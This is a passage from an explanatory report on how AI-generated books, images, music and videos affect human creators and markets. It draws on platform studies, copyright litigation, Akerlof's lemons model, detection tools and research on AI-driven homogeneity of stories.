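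Goldberg finds signs that weaker artists left. Average quality rose by 10 percent among all images and by 2 percent among images made without AI. Software rated quality by analysing the images, and in the 2025 version the rating was a prediction of sales, so it measures usage. By that measure, the works that disappeared were worse than average. This contradicts the claim in premise 4 that the losses fall on better works, although a licensing site's customers may value a useful picture over an original one.

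Artists who continued without AI moved towards more specialized subjects, while AI images tended to resemble one another. Specializing may not protect these artists for long, since Goldberg and Lam found in an earlier version of their paper that production in small markets had shifted almost completely to AI. Photographs of people were less affected, perhaps because the site required a signed release from anyone whose likeness appeared.

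### Why illustrators posted less

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studies Pixiv, a Japanese website where people share anime- and manga-style drawings. In October 2022, the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November, AI-made works made up about 22 percent of new illustrations but only 4 percent of comics, because the software could not reliably keep characters looking the same from panel to panel. The study therefore uses comic artists as a comparison group for illustrators.

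In the six months after the launch, uploads by illustrators already on the site fell 10.1 percent relative to those by comic artists. These illustrators had averaged about 1.6 uploads a month, so the drop came to about one picture each over the six months. Among illustrators who linked to places where they sold work or subscriptions, the drop was 14.3 percent. It was also larger among the most prolific 1 percent, which may be why studies of well-known artists tend to find bigger effects.

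Kim and colleagues found dilution of attention as well as crowding out. Bookmarks per post fell substantially for illustrations relative to comics, and many artists depend on this attention to find paying subscribers. Uploads and bookmarks both fell more among artists who drew characters from franchises with more AI pictures, such as Pokémon. The most exposed illustrators began drawing for a wider range of franchises and avoided the descriptive tags that AI users favoured.

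Fewer than 0.5 percent of Pixiv's existing artists used AI for most of their later posts, although others may have used it for sketches without saying so. Most AI pictures came from newcomers, who uploaded about 15 a month each. But more than four times as many new illustrators joined in those months without relying on AI, so the site was still attracting people who draw.

A fall in uploads can have a different cause, as Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, found on the art website DeviantArt. In November 2022 DeviantArt introduced its own image generator, DreamUp, and by default made its members' art available for training AI. It reversed the default two days later, but many artists remained angry. Lin compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 people who made jewellery, dolls and other crafts, none of whom used AI. The digital artists went on to post 21 percent fewer works than the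 craft artists. (With another statistical method, the drop was 12 percent and could have been chance.)

Lin then followed 1,467 of these artists who also had professional accounts on Instagram. The digital artists posted less on DeviantArt but about as much as before on Instagram, so they had probably not stopped making art. The quality of the works they shared, as measured by likes and comments, also stayed similar. Lin attributes the drop in DeviantArt posts to worry about AI training, since the digital artists' works showed no clear loss of views or downloads. However, the estimate for views is imprecise and is consistent with a loss of up to a quarter.

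Some Pixiv artists may likewise have moved their work elsewhere, which a study of one website cannot detect. Fear of AI training is a less complete explanation for Pixiv, because it would not obviously reduce bookmarks or make uploads fall more for the franchises with the most AI pictures.

### Why images and books differ

The table sets the findings side by side. A dash means that the researchers did not measure that kind of loss.

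| Study | Works by existing creators | Departures | Income or sales per work | Attention per work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reimers and Waldfogel, ebooks | Up from 2024 | – | – | About steady |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, self-published novels | – | – | Down in 7 of 8 genre groups | Fewer top ranks |
| Goldberg, stock images | Down 15% | Down 29% in active artists | Sales rate down 5% | – |
| Kim and colleagues, Pixiv | Down 10% | – | – | Fewer bookmarks |
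| Lin, DeviantArt | Down 21%, but not on Instagram | No clear change | – | No clear change |

Existing creators published less on all three image sites but more on Amazon. Part of this difference comes from what the researchers counted. Reimers and Waldfogel included every book by an existing author, with or without AI, while the main results for stock images and DeviantArt exclude either artists' AI works or the artists who used AI. About 11 percent of the artists in Lin's full sample adopted AI, and the adopters who were on DeviantArt before DreamUp then published 55 to 60 percent more. Excluding AI makes less difference on Pixiv, where few existing artists adopted it.

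Buyers also replace one image with another more readily than one novel with another. An editor who needs a picture of a woman filling up her car can judge one at a glance and rarely cares who made it. Readers of novels follow particular authors and series, and need hours to find out whether a new book is any good. The sales figures fit this explanation. By the calculation above, AI images made up about 64 percent of new stock images and 60 percent of sales, so they sold almost as well as the others. AI novels sold only about half as well as novels without AI text.

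Timing probably matters too, because image generators were good enough to compete by late 2022, when novels written largely by AI still had almost no sales. If sales of AI novels keep growing, the book market may become more like the stock image market.

Authors also have less freedom to withhold their work in protest than artists who post free pictures on DeviantArt. Those artists can take their pictures to Instagram and keep most of the benefit, while a novelist who leaves Amazon loses access to a shop with over two-thirds of the world's ebook market, according to Reimers and Waldfogel.

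None of these studies covers work done to order, where creators can lose income without any rival work appearing for sale. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* describes a survey in which 22 percent of Japanese creators reported a fall in income. The most common explanation, given by 40 percent, was that clients had cut their orders and used AI instead. Only 24 percent blamed competitors who used AI. Some creators may have misjudged why clients cut their orders, but their answers suggest that studies of online shops miss a good part of the lost income.

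### Market dilution in copyright law

Evidence that AI-generated works dilute the market for existing ones could decide some of the American lawsuits over AI training. Authors and publishers accuse AI companies of copying their works without permission to train models, and the companies answer that this was fair use. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) lists the four factors that courts weigh in deciding fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A pirated copy of a novel harms the novel's market by substituting for the original. Under the theory of market dilution, a model trained on romance novels can also harm their market by producing thousands of new ones that draw readers away, even if the new novels copy none of the originals' sentences.

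Judge Vince Chhabria considered the dilution theory in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court, N.D. California, June 2025). He ruled for Meta and noted that the plaintiffs had not provided the evidence the theory needs. But Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) explains that he suggested dilution could defeat a fair use defence even when the use is highly transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose. Within days of that ruling, another judge rejected the dilution argument in a similar case against Anthropic, according to Troutman (2025).

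In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. It rejected fair use for a legal search engine that Ross had trained on material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' service. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for a group that represents copyright owners, argues that the ruling could hurt generative AI companies' fair use defenses. But Ross was building a direct competitor to Westlaw, and losing customers to a direct competitor is a more familiar kind of harm than dilution.

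Dilution is now at issue in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. Kang (2026) reports in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that at least 44 of the 56 briefs from outside groups discuss it. The Association of American Publishers warns that publishers could lose revenue and visibility to AI books built on their own works. The Authors Alliance, for which Kang writes, calls dilution "ordinary competition". It argues that copyright protects authors against substitutes for their own works, not against other books that compete for the same readers.

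Proof that authors' incomes had fallen would not be enough to decide such a case. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, point out that competition without copying is not infringement, so liability would have to rest on the copying that made the AI books possible. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could write romances that sold just as well, authors would lose the same income without any infringement. No one has yet measured how well such a model's novels would sell.

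## Filtering: how readers, editors and platforms sort works after entry

Bad books take sales from good ones mainly when readers have trouble telling them apart. Once anyone can publish, the job of separating good from bad passes from gatekeepers to the people and software that sort works after publication. Defenders of open publishing expect these filters to keep up with the number of new works. The classic account of a market without such filters is about used cars.

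### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which owners know whether their cars are defective ("lemons") but buyers don't. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for the owners of good cars. They keep their cars, so most of the cars on sale are lemons. This withdrawal of good products is called adverse selection.

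The same thing could happen to books. Suppose a shop sells novels that readers cannot tell apart before buying. A careful novel is worth $7 to a reader, and its author needs $5 a copy to keep writing. A hasty one is worth $1, and its author needs only 10 cents. Readers will pay no more than the average novel is worth to them.

| Careful novels | Hasty novels | Most a reader will pay | Careful authors |
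|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | $5.80 | keep writing |
| 80 | 40 | $5.00 | only just keep writing |
| 80 | 60 | $4.43 | stop |
| 0 | 60 | $1.00 | have gone |

Readers would gladly pay $6 for a careful novel if they could recognize one, and its author would accept, but the sale no longer happens. Akerlof counts such lost sales as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose. In this example, the careful authors all leave once there are more than 40 hasty novels, with no sign of trouble before then.

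The authors all leave together because each needs $5. In Akerlof's example, quality varies continuously and the best cars leave the market first. A car is worth between 0 and 2 to its owner, and 1.5 times as much to a buyer. At a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price. So no car sells at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

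### How well the model fits online shops

Online shops meet the model's main condition, because authors know how much care went into their books and shoppers mostly don't. Subscription services also come close to a single price for everything, since Kindle Unlimited pays the same rate per page for every book.

Amazon also helps buyers by letting them read the opening of a Kindle book before buying it and return a purchase within a few days. Where authors are paid per page read, a book that readers abandon earns less. Reviews warn later buyers. An author's reputation probably helps most, because a novelist who wants to sell the second book in a series has good reason not to cheat readers of the first. Reputation does much less to restrain a producer who can publish under a new name every week, and it doesn't help an honest beginner.

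The model therefore fits guidebooks better than songs, which listeners can judge almost at once. So far, the evidence on departures also doesn't look much like adverse selection, in which the best sellers leave first. Existing authors on Amazon have published more, and the artists who left the stock image site Goldberg studied seem to have been the weaker ones.

### Readers' reviews

Reviews are the oldest online filter, and some reviewers now complain that AI wrote the book. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and used a language model to identify 38 (4.4 percent) that accused AI of writing the book. The share was highest for books about generative AI, at 35 percent, although all of those accusations concerned three titles. Gardening books were next, at 5.7 percent.

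At least two of the accusations were false, because they concerned books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Of the 36 that Dibia could classify, seven gave no evidence and 15 rested mainly on the prose style or a lack of depth. Only seven relied on something more concrete, such as AI-generated pictures or an author who did not seem to exist. Reviewers who found a book shallow were also about three times as likely to blame AI if the book was about AI as if it was about gardening, history or self-help, so honest authors who write about AI run a greater risk of suspicion.

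Dibia found no sign that suspicion of AI authorship hurt sales. The accused books ranked slightly higher on the bestseller lists than the others, although the difference could be due to chance. The most accused book averaged 4.1 stars across 4,603 reviews, even though half of its most prominent critical reviews said AI had written it. But the study included only bestsellers, so it would have missed any book that suspicion had kept off the bestseller lists.

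Dibia proposes that shops warn buyers only when several reviewers independently cite concrete evidence. Four of the 78 books would have qualified. This rule would protect authors from isolated accusations, but the warning would come only after several people had bought the book and been disappointed.

Most people are also bad at recognizing AI-made work. Dibia cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-descriptions correctly 50 to 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55 percent. People who write with AI every day do much better. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) cites a blind test by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos in which 97 percent of listeners in eight countries could not tell AI-made songs from human ones.

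### Magazine editors

Magazine editors reject bad stories before customers pay for them, but every submission takes up an editor's time. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld lets anyone submit stories for free. In February 2023 it received about 500 machine-written stories along with 700 ordinary ones before its editor, Neil Clarke, closed submissions on the 20th. Clarke believed most of the people sending machine-written stories were following online advice about making money with AI. The magazine paid 12 cents a word, so a 4,000-word story would have earned $480.

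Clarke found the machine-written stories bad and fairly easy to spot, but there were too many of them to handle easily. If an editor needs three minutes to open and reject a story, rejecting 500 takes 25 hours, and the senders may have spent less time producing them.

Clarkesworld reopened the next month. Its guidelines exclude stories written, developed or improved with AI, and the magazine may ban anyone who submits one. Asimov's Science Fiction adopted a similar rule. Clarke also built software, modelled on spam filters, that moves suspicious stories to the back of the queue. A person still reads them, so an honest writer whom the software misjudges waits longer but can still be published. Clarke opposed a submission fee, which would have deterred people who send stories in bulk but also writers who could not afford it.

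### Amazon's upload limit and disclosure rule

Amazon has no editors to overwhelm, but in September 2023 it limited self-publishers to three new titles a day. The limit stops the crudest flooding without affecting ordinary authors. It still allows more than 1,000 books a year, far more than the 200-plus novels that the romance writer mentioned earlier reportedly released in a year. About 3,300 accounts working at the limit could have produced the roughly 300,000 ebooks that appeared each month in late 2025. A limit of one book a month would have much more effect, but it would also restrict fast honest writers and small publishers reissuing old titles.

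Amazon introduced a disclosure rule at about the same time. Authors must tell the company if a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations, even if they edited them heavily. They don't have to disclose using AI to correct or improve their own writing. As Dibia points out, Amazon relies on authors to report honestly and does not show their answers to shoppers. The rule may help Amazon, but it does not reduce buyers' ignorance, which causes the problem in Akerlof's model.

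Authors rarely volunteer the information to readers. None did in the sample that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied, though some may have told Amazon.

### How audiences respond to an AI label

Authors who use AI have a good reason not to disclose it. Dibia cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it. In another experiment, 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning when the paintings were labelled as made by AI. Even before chatbots, readers rated computer-written news more favourably when researchers told them that a journalist had written it.

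These experiments show that a label changes how people judge the same work. In a blind test, readers rated AI poems higher than human ones for rhythm and beauty. For someone who cares only about the words on the page, an AI label can therefore be misleading about quality. But many people also care who made a work, just as some buyers pay more for handmade furniture, and they need the label to get what they want.

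Voluntary AI labels work badly both for authors who use AI and for those who do not. Authors who disclose their use of AI lose readers, while those who say nothing pass for human authors. Human authors suffer because people distrust AI writing most when they know that some of what they are reading may be AI-made but not which parts. A mandatory label would solve this, but someone would have to check what authors declare.

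### How accurate AI detectors are

Software can do some of the checking. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, of the University of Chicago, tested three commercial detectors and a free one on nearly 2,000 human-written passages and on AI-written counterparts. Pangram Labs' detector did best, and could catch nearly all of the AI text while wrongly flagging at most 1 in 200 human passages. The free detector often flagged human writing as AI.

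A detector's accuracy also depends heavily on how the text was produced. Dibia cites a test on literary prose in which leading detectors caught 97 percent of one kind of AI writing but only 3 percent of another. A positive result from a good detector is therefore much more informative than a negative one.

Even a low rate of false accusations affects many people on a large platform. Roughly 1.4 million human-written ebooks have come out on Amazon each year recently, so wrongly flagging 1 in 200 would put about 7,000 books a year under suspicion.

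The share of accusations that are false depends on how common AI books are. Suppose a detector catches 97 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of other books.

| AI books in 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,850 | 25 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 97 | about 50 | about 34% |

The same software's flags are nearly always right in a category where half the books are AI-made, but wrong about a third of the time where only 1 in 100 is. A shop that removed every flagged book would do the most damage in categories with few AI-made books, where a filter is least needed. Flags are better suited to Clarke's queue, because a person makes the final decision there.

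Even a perfect detector would identify only how someone made a work, not whether it is good. Expert judgment is not an easy alternative. Dibia cites a study in which professional copy-editors, asked whether passages were "slop", agreed with one another little more often than by chance.

### Labels and recommendations on music services

Music services mostly accept AI-made tracks, but differ in how they rank and pay for them. *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) compares their policies. Apple Music and Amazon Music focus on admission, asking distributors for accurate information about each track and proof of consent for AI training. Deezer does not recommend fully AI-made tracks and lets listeners hide them. Tidal also uses detection software and pays nothing for such tracks. Spotify pays normal royalties on genuine streams, but keeps music it considers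 "slop and spam" out of its recommendations.

Spotify announced on 20 October 2026 that it had excluded more than 50 million tracks from recommendations that year. According to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026), the company draws on information about each track, upload patterns, listeners' reactions and outside detection tools. It acknowledged that AI detection has limits. Listeners can still find many of the tracks by searching for them.

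Spotify also reported removing more than 75 million tracks for serious or repeated violations, but did not say over what period. McNeal (2026), in *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, says these removals took place in the past year. Spotify had already announced the same total in September 2025 for the preceding 12 months, however, so the figure may not include any new removals. The total is still large compared with Spotify's catalogue, which the company describes as "over 100 million tracks".

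Leaving a track out of recommendations by mistake does less harm than deleting it, but the musician may find the error harder to notice, because a song that Spotify has stopped recommending has few listeners, like most songs. Spotify adjusted its filter after studying tracks that people ignored, rejected or skipped. This should help it find unwanted music no matter who made it, but it could also filter out difficult music that a small audience loves and everyone else skips.

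In September 2026, Spotify began putting an "AI Persona" badge on artists whose public identity appears to be AI-generated. It had faced criticism over the Velvet Sundown, an invented band that attracted a large audience in the summer of 2025 with AI-generated photographs of its supposed members (Fortune, 2026). Spotify asks such artists to identify themselves and also reviews profiles, starting with those that have larger audiences. By default, it recommends badged artists only to people who follow them. When reviewers add a badge, they notify the artist, who can appeal. The badge covers the artist's identity, not the music, so a real musician who releases AI-made songs does not get one. For the songs, Spotify relies on musicians to disclose their use of AI in the credits.

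Spotify also certifies people as human. It had verified more than 300,000 artists by October, and says that verified profiles account for over 99 percent of the artists listeners actively search for. This avoids a difficulty with detectors, because an established musician can point to concerts and a long career, but someone uploading a first song has much less to show. Akerlof foresaw that private institutions would arise to vouch for quality, and warned that they could accumulate power "with ill consequences". A badge that affects who gets heard gives Spotify some of the power that record labels used to have.

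Some listeners don't want to wait for the services to act. 404 Media describes volunteers who build their own detectors and public lists of AI-made music. A musician listed by mistake has to persuade these volunteers to correct the list.

### Mass removal and wrongful removal

Video platforms have gone further and closed whole channels. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Google's research site, describes a system at an unnamed major video platform. The system looks for groups of related accounts that publish large amounts of synthetic spam. Over six months the platform closed 130,000 channels belonging to 50,000 groups, an average of 2.6 channels per group.

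Looking for related accounts is probably safer than judging videos one at a time, since an honest creator seldom runs a network of channels full of similar material. The paper's abstract gives no rate of wrongful closures, so it is hard to know how much safer. A rate of 1 percent would mean 1,300 wrongful closures. Liu and colleagues report that the software halved human review, saving about 83 hours. If that figure covers the whole six months, reviewers spent about another 83 hours, or six seconds per group, and cannot have examined most of the groups with any care. The figure may refer to a shorter period, however.

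In January 2026 YouTube also closed 16 prominent channels, which had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views between them, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). By June, people who make their own videos but never appear on camera were complaining that YouTube's recommendations had begun to favour visible hosts. Their channels were still open, but they believed they were losing viewers because their videos resembled mass-produced ones. They may be right, but they can't see how YouTube ranks their videos, and an audience can shrink for many reasons.

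YouTube was also testing a survey that asked viewers to rate videos as AI "slop" on a five-point scale. Most people are poor at recognizing AI, so these ratings may reflect little more than whether viewers liked the video. They could still be useful if YouTube treats them as opinions about quality. In July, YouTube also tightened its payment rules. TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！* (2026) reports that channels can no longer earn advertising income if they upload large numbers of repetitive, low-quality videos, emotionally manipulative ones, or ones in which AI characters discuss sensitive subjects. These rules also cover human-made work, so YouTube can enforce much of them without proving how a video was made.

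Mass producers can also turn a platform's automatic enforcement against other creators. In October 2026, Media Nov Records, a company that fills YouTube with AI-generated loop videos, used an automated tool to claim that it owned Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. Filing the false claim took the company almost no effort. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that YouTube removed Shokin's five-year-old video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. She had used up the ordinary appeals by the time a reporter emailed Media Nov, which then dropped the claim within minutes. YouTube was enforcing copyright rather than filtering out AI, and one case does not show how often mass producers do this.

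### Whether filters catch up

The table compares the filters on how long they took, how often they are known to make mistakes, and who pays for them.

| Filter | Delay | Mistakes | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' reviews | Until several people have bought the work | Some accusations certainly false | Early buyers, wrongly accused authors |
| Clarkesworld's queue | A few weeks' closure in 2023 | Probably few, because a person reads every story | Editors, and honest writers who wait longer |
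| Amazon's upload limit | 10 months after ChatGPT | Few, because hardly any author reaches it | Almost nobody |
| Spotify's AI Persona badge | Over a year after the Velvet Sundown | Unknown; artists can appeal | Spotify, wrongly labelled artists |
| Mass closure of channels | Unknown | Unknown | Wrongly removed creators |

The delays are similar to Panda's, which Google released 14 months after critics began writing about content farms. Platforms usually respond within a year or so of a public embarrassment. But the quickest and most accurate filter in the table depends on editors reading everything, and outsiders can't check the error rates of the filters that handle millions of works. Spotify and Google have reported how much they removed, but outsiders can't tell from those totals how many removals were mistakes.

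AI-made tracks get very few of Deezer's streams, so filters seem to be keeping them away from most listeners. Nobody can say how much of this is due to Deezer's own filter, because most new songs have few listeners anyway. But sales of self-published novels with substantial AI text have been growing quickly. Either the filters for books are failing or many readers have found AI novels they enjoy. Amazon couldn't tell which from sales figures alone, but it could from its data on the rates of refunds and unfinished books.

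Cost only partly explains why the large platforms use so little human judgement. If Amazon paid someone $20 an hour to spend half an hour on each new ebook, checking 300,000 books a month would cost $3 million, less than 5 percent of what it paid Kindle Unlimited authors for June 2026. In half an hour a reviewer could not judge a novel but could notice an unreadable text, a copied book or a gardening guide with photographs of the wrong plants. Amazon has little reason to spend the money while buyers, and authors who lose sales, bear most of the cost of a bad book.

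## Where generative AI differs from the earlier cases

Premise 5 of the argument from precedent is that generative AI repeats the conditions of the earlier cases on a larger scale. Content farms and book stuffers relied on cheap human labour or crude software, and much of what they made was poor enough for platforms to recognize and demote. Generative AI costs less than that labour and often writes better. It is also trained on the works it competes with, and some large platforms now offer it to their users.

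### The cost of an article, a novel and a song

Demand Media spent about $17.70 on an article. For novels, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides the best comparison. The researchers hired 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes. At their rates, 100,000 words would cost $25,000. The same amount of raw text from an AI model cost $3, or a median of $81 with extra training on one author's books.

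Prices for AI-made songs are harder to find, but as a rough guide, Michael Smith agreed in a 2018 contract to pay at least $2,000 a month for 1,000 to 10,000 songs.

| Work | Made by people | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Short article | $17.70 (Demand Media, 2009) | 1.5 cents for 500 words |
| 100,000-word novel | $25,000 | $3 to $81 |
| Song | about $10, plus the musician's time | at least 20 cents to $2 (Smith's contract) |

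The $3 pays only for raw text, which someone still has to turn into a readable book. Twenty hours of that work at $20 an hour would raise the cost to about $400. Most self-published novelists also don't receive $25,000. They write first and hope to earn something later, so AI mostly saves them time.

Even so, the difference in cost changes which books are worth publishing. A 100,000-word novel fills about 540 of Amazon's standardized pages and earns roughly $2.70 each time a Kindle Unlimited subscriber finishes it. A novel that costs $3 to produce therefore needs two readers to recover its cost, one that costs $81 needs 30, and one that costs $25,000 needs more than 9,000. The prolific romance writer mentioned earlier reportedly sold about 250 copies per title. A novel with that many readers would earn $675, about eight times the $81 cost but less than 3% of the $25,000 cost.

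The earlier cases are a good guide to how cost will affect producers' behavior, but producers using generative AI will probably produce more works than those cases suggest. Video is a partial exception. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that OpenAI shut down Sora, its AI video service, because it used too much computing power.

### Blind comparisons with professional work

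Content farms could publish only what a freelancer would produce for $15. To see how AI compares with much better writers, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked their 28 writers and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. Both received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen.

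Readers then saw one human passage and one AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people. The researchers repeated the test for 30 living authors, using versions of GPT-4o they had trained further on each author's complete works.

The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The paper gives most of its results as odds ratios, converted here to percentages.

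| Question | Ordinary AI, experts | Ordinary AI, general readers | Specially trained AI, experts | Specially trained AI, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | 27% | 57% | 58% | 70% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% | 74% | 80% |

Experts clearly preferred human writing to the ordinary models' writing, while general readers slightly preferred the AI writing. After the models received extra training, both groups preferred the AI writing. The training also removed many of the clichés that had put experts off, and Pangram's detector flagged only 3 percent of the resulting passages as AI-written.

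A 450-word passage doesn't test whether a model can sustain a plot for 300 pages. The human writers were also imitating someone else, which may not be what they do best. General readers hardly agreed with one another about which passages were better written, so their majority preferences reflect a weak average tendency. On the other hand, the models date from 2024, and far more capable ones have since replaced them.

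Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind New York Times quiz in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages to human ones. These readers chose to take the quiz, and 54 percent is close to an even split, but a producer whose novels cost a few dollars can do well even if only half of readers prefer them.

In the best-known test of music, in October 2025, Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer and asked whether each was fully AI-generated, not which they preferred. Wendel reports that 97 percent failed. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) says that two of the tracks were AI-made rock songs and the third was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

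If passing meant getting all three tracks right, someone who flipped a coin for each would have passed 12.5 percent of the time. Only 3 percent of listeners passed, so something about these tracks seems to have misled people. They may have assumed that music is human unless it sounds odd. The test is good evidence that AI can pass for a rock band, but it used too few tracks to be good evidence of how often listeners are fooled in general. It also didn't measure whether they would enjoy AI music as much once they knew it was AI-made. In the same survey, 40 percent of streaming users said they would skip a fully AI-made song without listening.

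The earlier cases are therefore a weaker guide to the quality of AI works than to their quantity. Google's Panda update worked because cheap articles tended to be worse than expensive ones. That link between cost and quality is weakening. Even in ebooks, where AI works are still worse than human ones, the gap has been shrinking. If AI works become as good as readers want, readers will lose little as those works spread, but human authors will face a stronger competitor than eHow was.

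### Learning from the works they compete with

Content farms and ebook scammers also borrowed from existing works, but generative AI depends on those works more heavily. To make their specially trained models, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought each author's complete works as ebooks and cut them into short passages. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage and trained the model to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. The models' output shared few word sequences with the originals. Models trained on a small body of work did about as well as those trained on a large one, so authors who have written few books are no safer from imitation.

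In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria suggested that AI books would take few sales from famous authors and more from unknown ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite their results as evidence of the opposite, because readers liked the AI imitations of authors known for distinctive voices. But their test compared the AI passages with imitations by other people, not with new writing by authors such as Han Kang, so it doesn't show that an author's own fans would accept an AI substitute.

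A newspaper had no legal claim against eHow for publishing a competing article, since copyright doesn't protect facts or topics. Authors, by contrast, can at least argue in court that AI companies copied their books to build a competing product. The US Copyright Office has taken seriously the theory that this copying harms authors by diluting their markets, although it called the theory "uncharted territory". If courts accept it, AI companies might have to pay authors or stop using their books.

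### Whether AI makes works more alike

Demand Media's freelancers wrote to similar templates, but there were 10,000 of them. A few AI models now write a large share of new ebooks. If those models tend to produce the same stories, more books may add little variety.

In an influential 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, described in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from AI, but those stories were also more similar to one another. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies of AI and creativity, with 8,214 participants in total, and found that AI help reduced the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect.

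In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied where in the writing process the sameness arises. They passed each story along a chain in which one participant planned it, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. Some chains were all people and others were all copies of GPT-4 Turbo. Readers rated the all-AI stories more creative on average, at 5.10 out of 7 against 4.35 for the all-human stories. But the AI stories were less diverse, scoring 0.19 against 0.53 on a measure where identical stories would score 0. Two separate AI chains came up with the same plot, about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

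Adding one person to an AI chain increased diversity, most of all when that person planned or revised the story. Readers found the stories less creative when a person revised them, but not when a person planned them. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with metaphors. People's metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas, but stayed varied when AI only refined ideas people already had. An author who uses AI to polish their own plot may therefore add more variety than one who asks AI for a plot.

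Newer models than GPT-4 Turbo have the same tendency. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by amateur writers with stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, all written from the same 44 prompts. The paper used software to judge which of two stories had a plot more similar to that of a reference story. When the reference was by a person and the choice was between a human story and an AI story, the software picked the human one only 31 percent of the time. AI stories seem to fall near the middle of the range of human stories, so each resembles many of them, but the extremes are missing.

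Stories by the same model were also very similar to each other, but comparing them with stories by different people is a little unfair, because one person answering the same prompt twice might repeat themselves too. Comparing different models avoids this problem, and their stories still resembled one another more than they resembled human ones.

Some researchers think the case that AI models give similar answers has been overstated. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a widely discussed paper, argued that different models converge on the same answers to open-ended questions. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined its main example, in which models wrote metaphors about time, and found that the answers did not form the two groups the paper had described. They also object that the paper compared answers to one question with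 answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to differ more. They conclude that the published evidence does not settle whether models converge.

How people use a model also considerably affects how similar its texts are. Thennal D K and Hatzel found little benefit from telling models what to avoid or from making their word choices more random. But *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports that giving the model a different author's biography for each text reduced the average similarity of its literary fiction from 0.68 to 0.58. A mass producer could automate this at almost no cost, but will do so only if variety is profitable.

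Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether bonuses affect how varied AI-assisted writing is. In two experiments, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera, with or without a chatbot. Half could win a bonus for originality and the rest for technical quality. The chatbot's first drafts were very similar to one another, but people edited them so much that the finished texts were far more varied. AI-assisted texts were still more alike than unaided ones on most measures. Among people using AI, the originality bonus made the camera pitches more varied on six of seven measures, though its effect on the stories was too small to be certain. Participants with the most AI experience kept more of the chatbot's wording.

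In the earlier cases, producers already had a reason to imitate whatever was popular. With generative AI, the tool itself also makes works more alike, so the earlier cases understate the risk of sameness. The experiments with bonuses suggest that platforms could counteract part of this effect, but a platform that ranks by engagement rewards different work only when it attracts more attention.

### Platforms with their own AI generators

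Google demoted content farms because users who disliked the results could switch to Bing. Today some platforms also have an interest in the spread of AI-made work, because they supply the tools that make it or run feeds of AI-made video.

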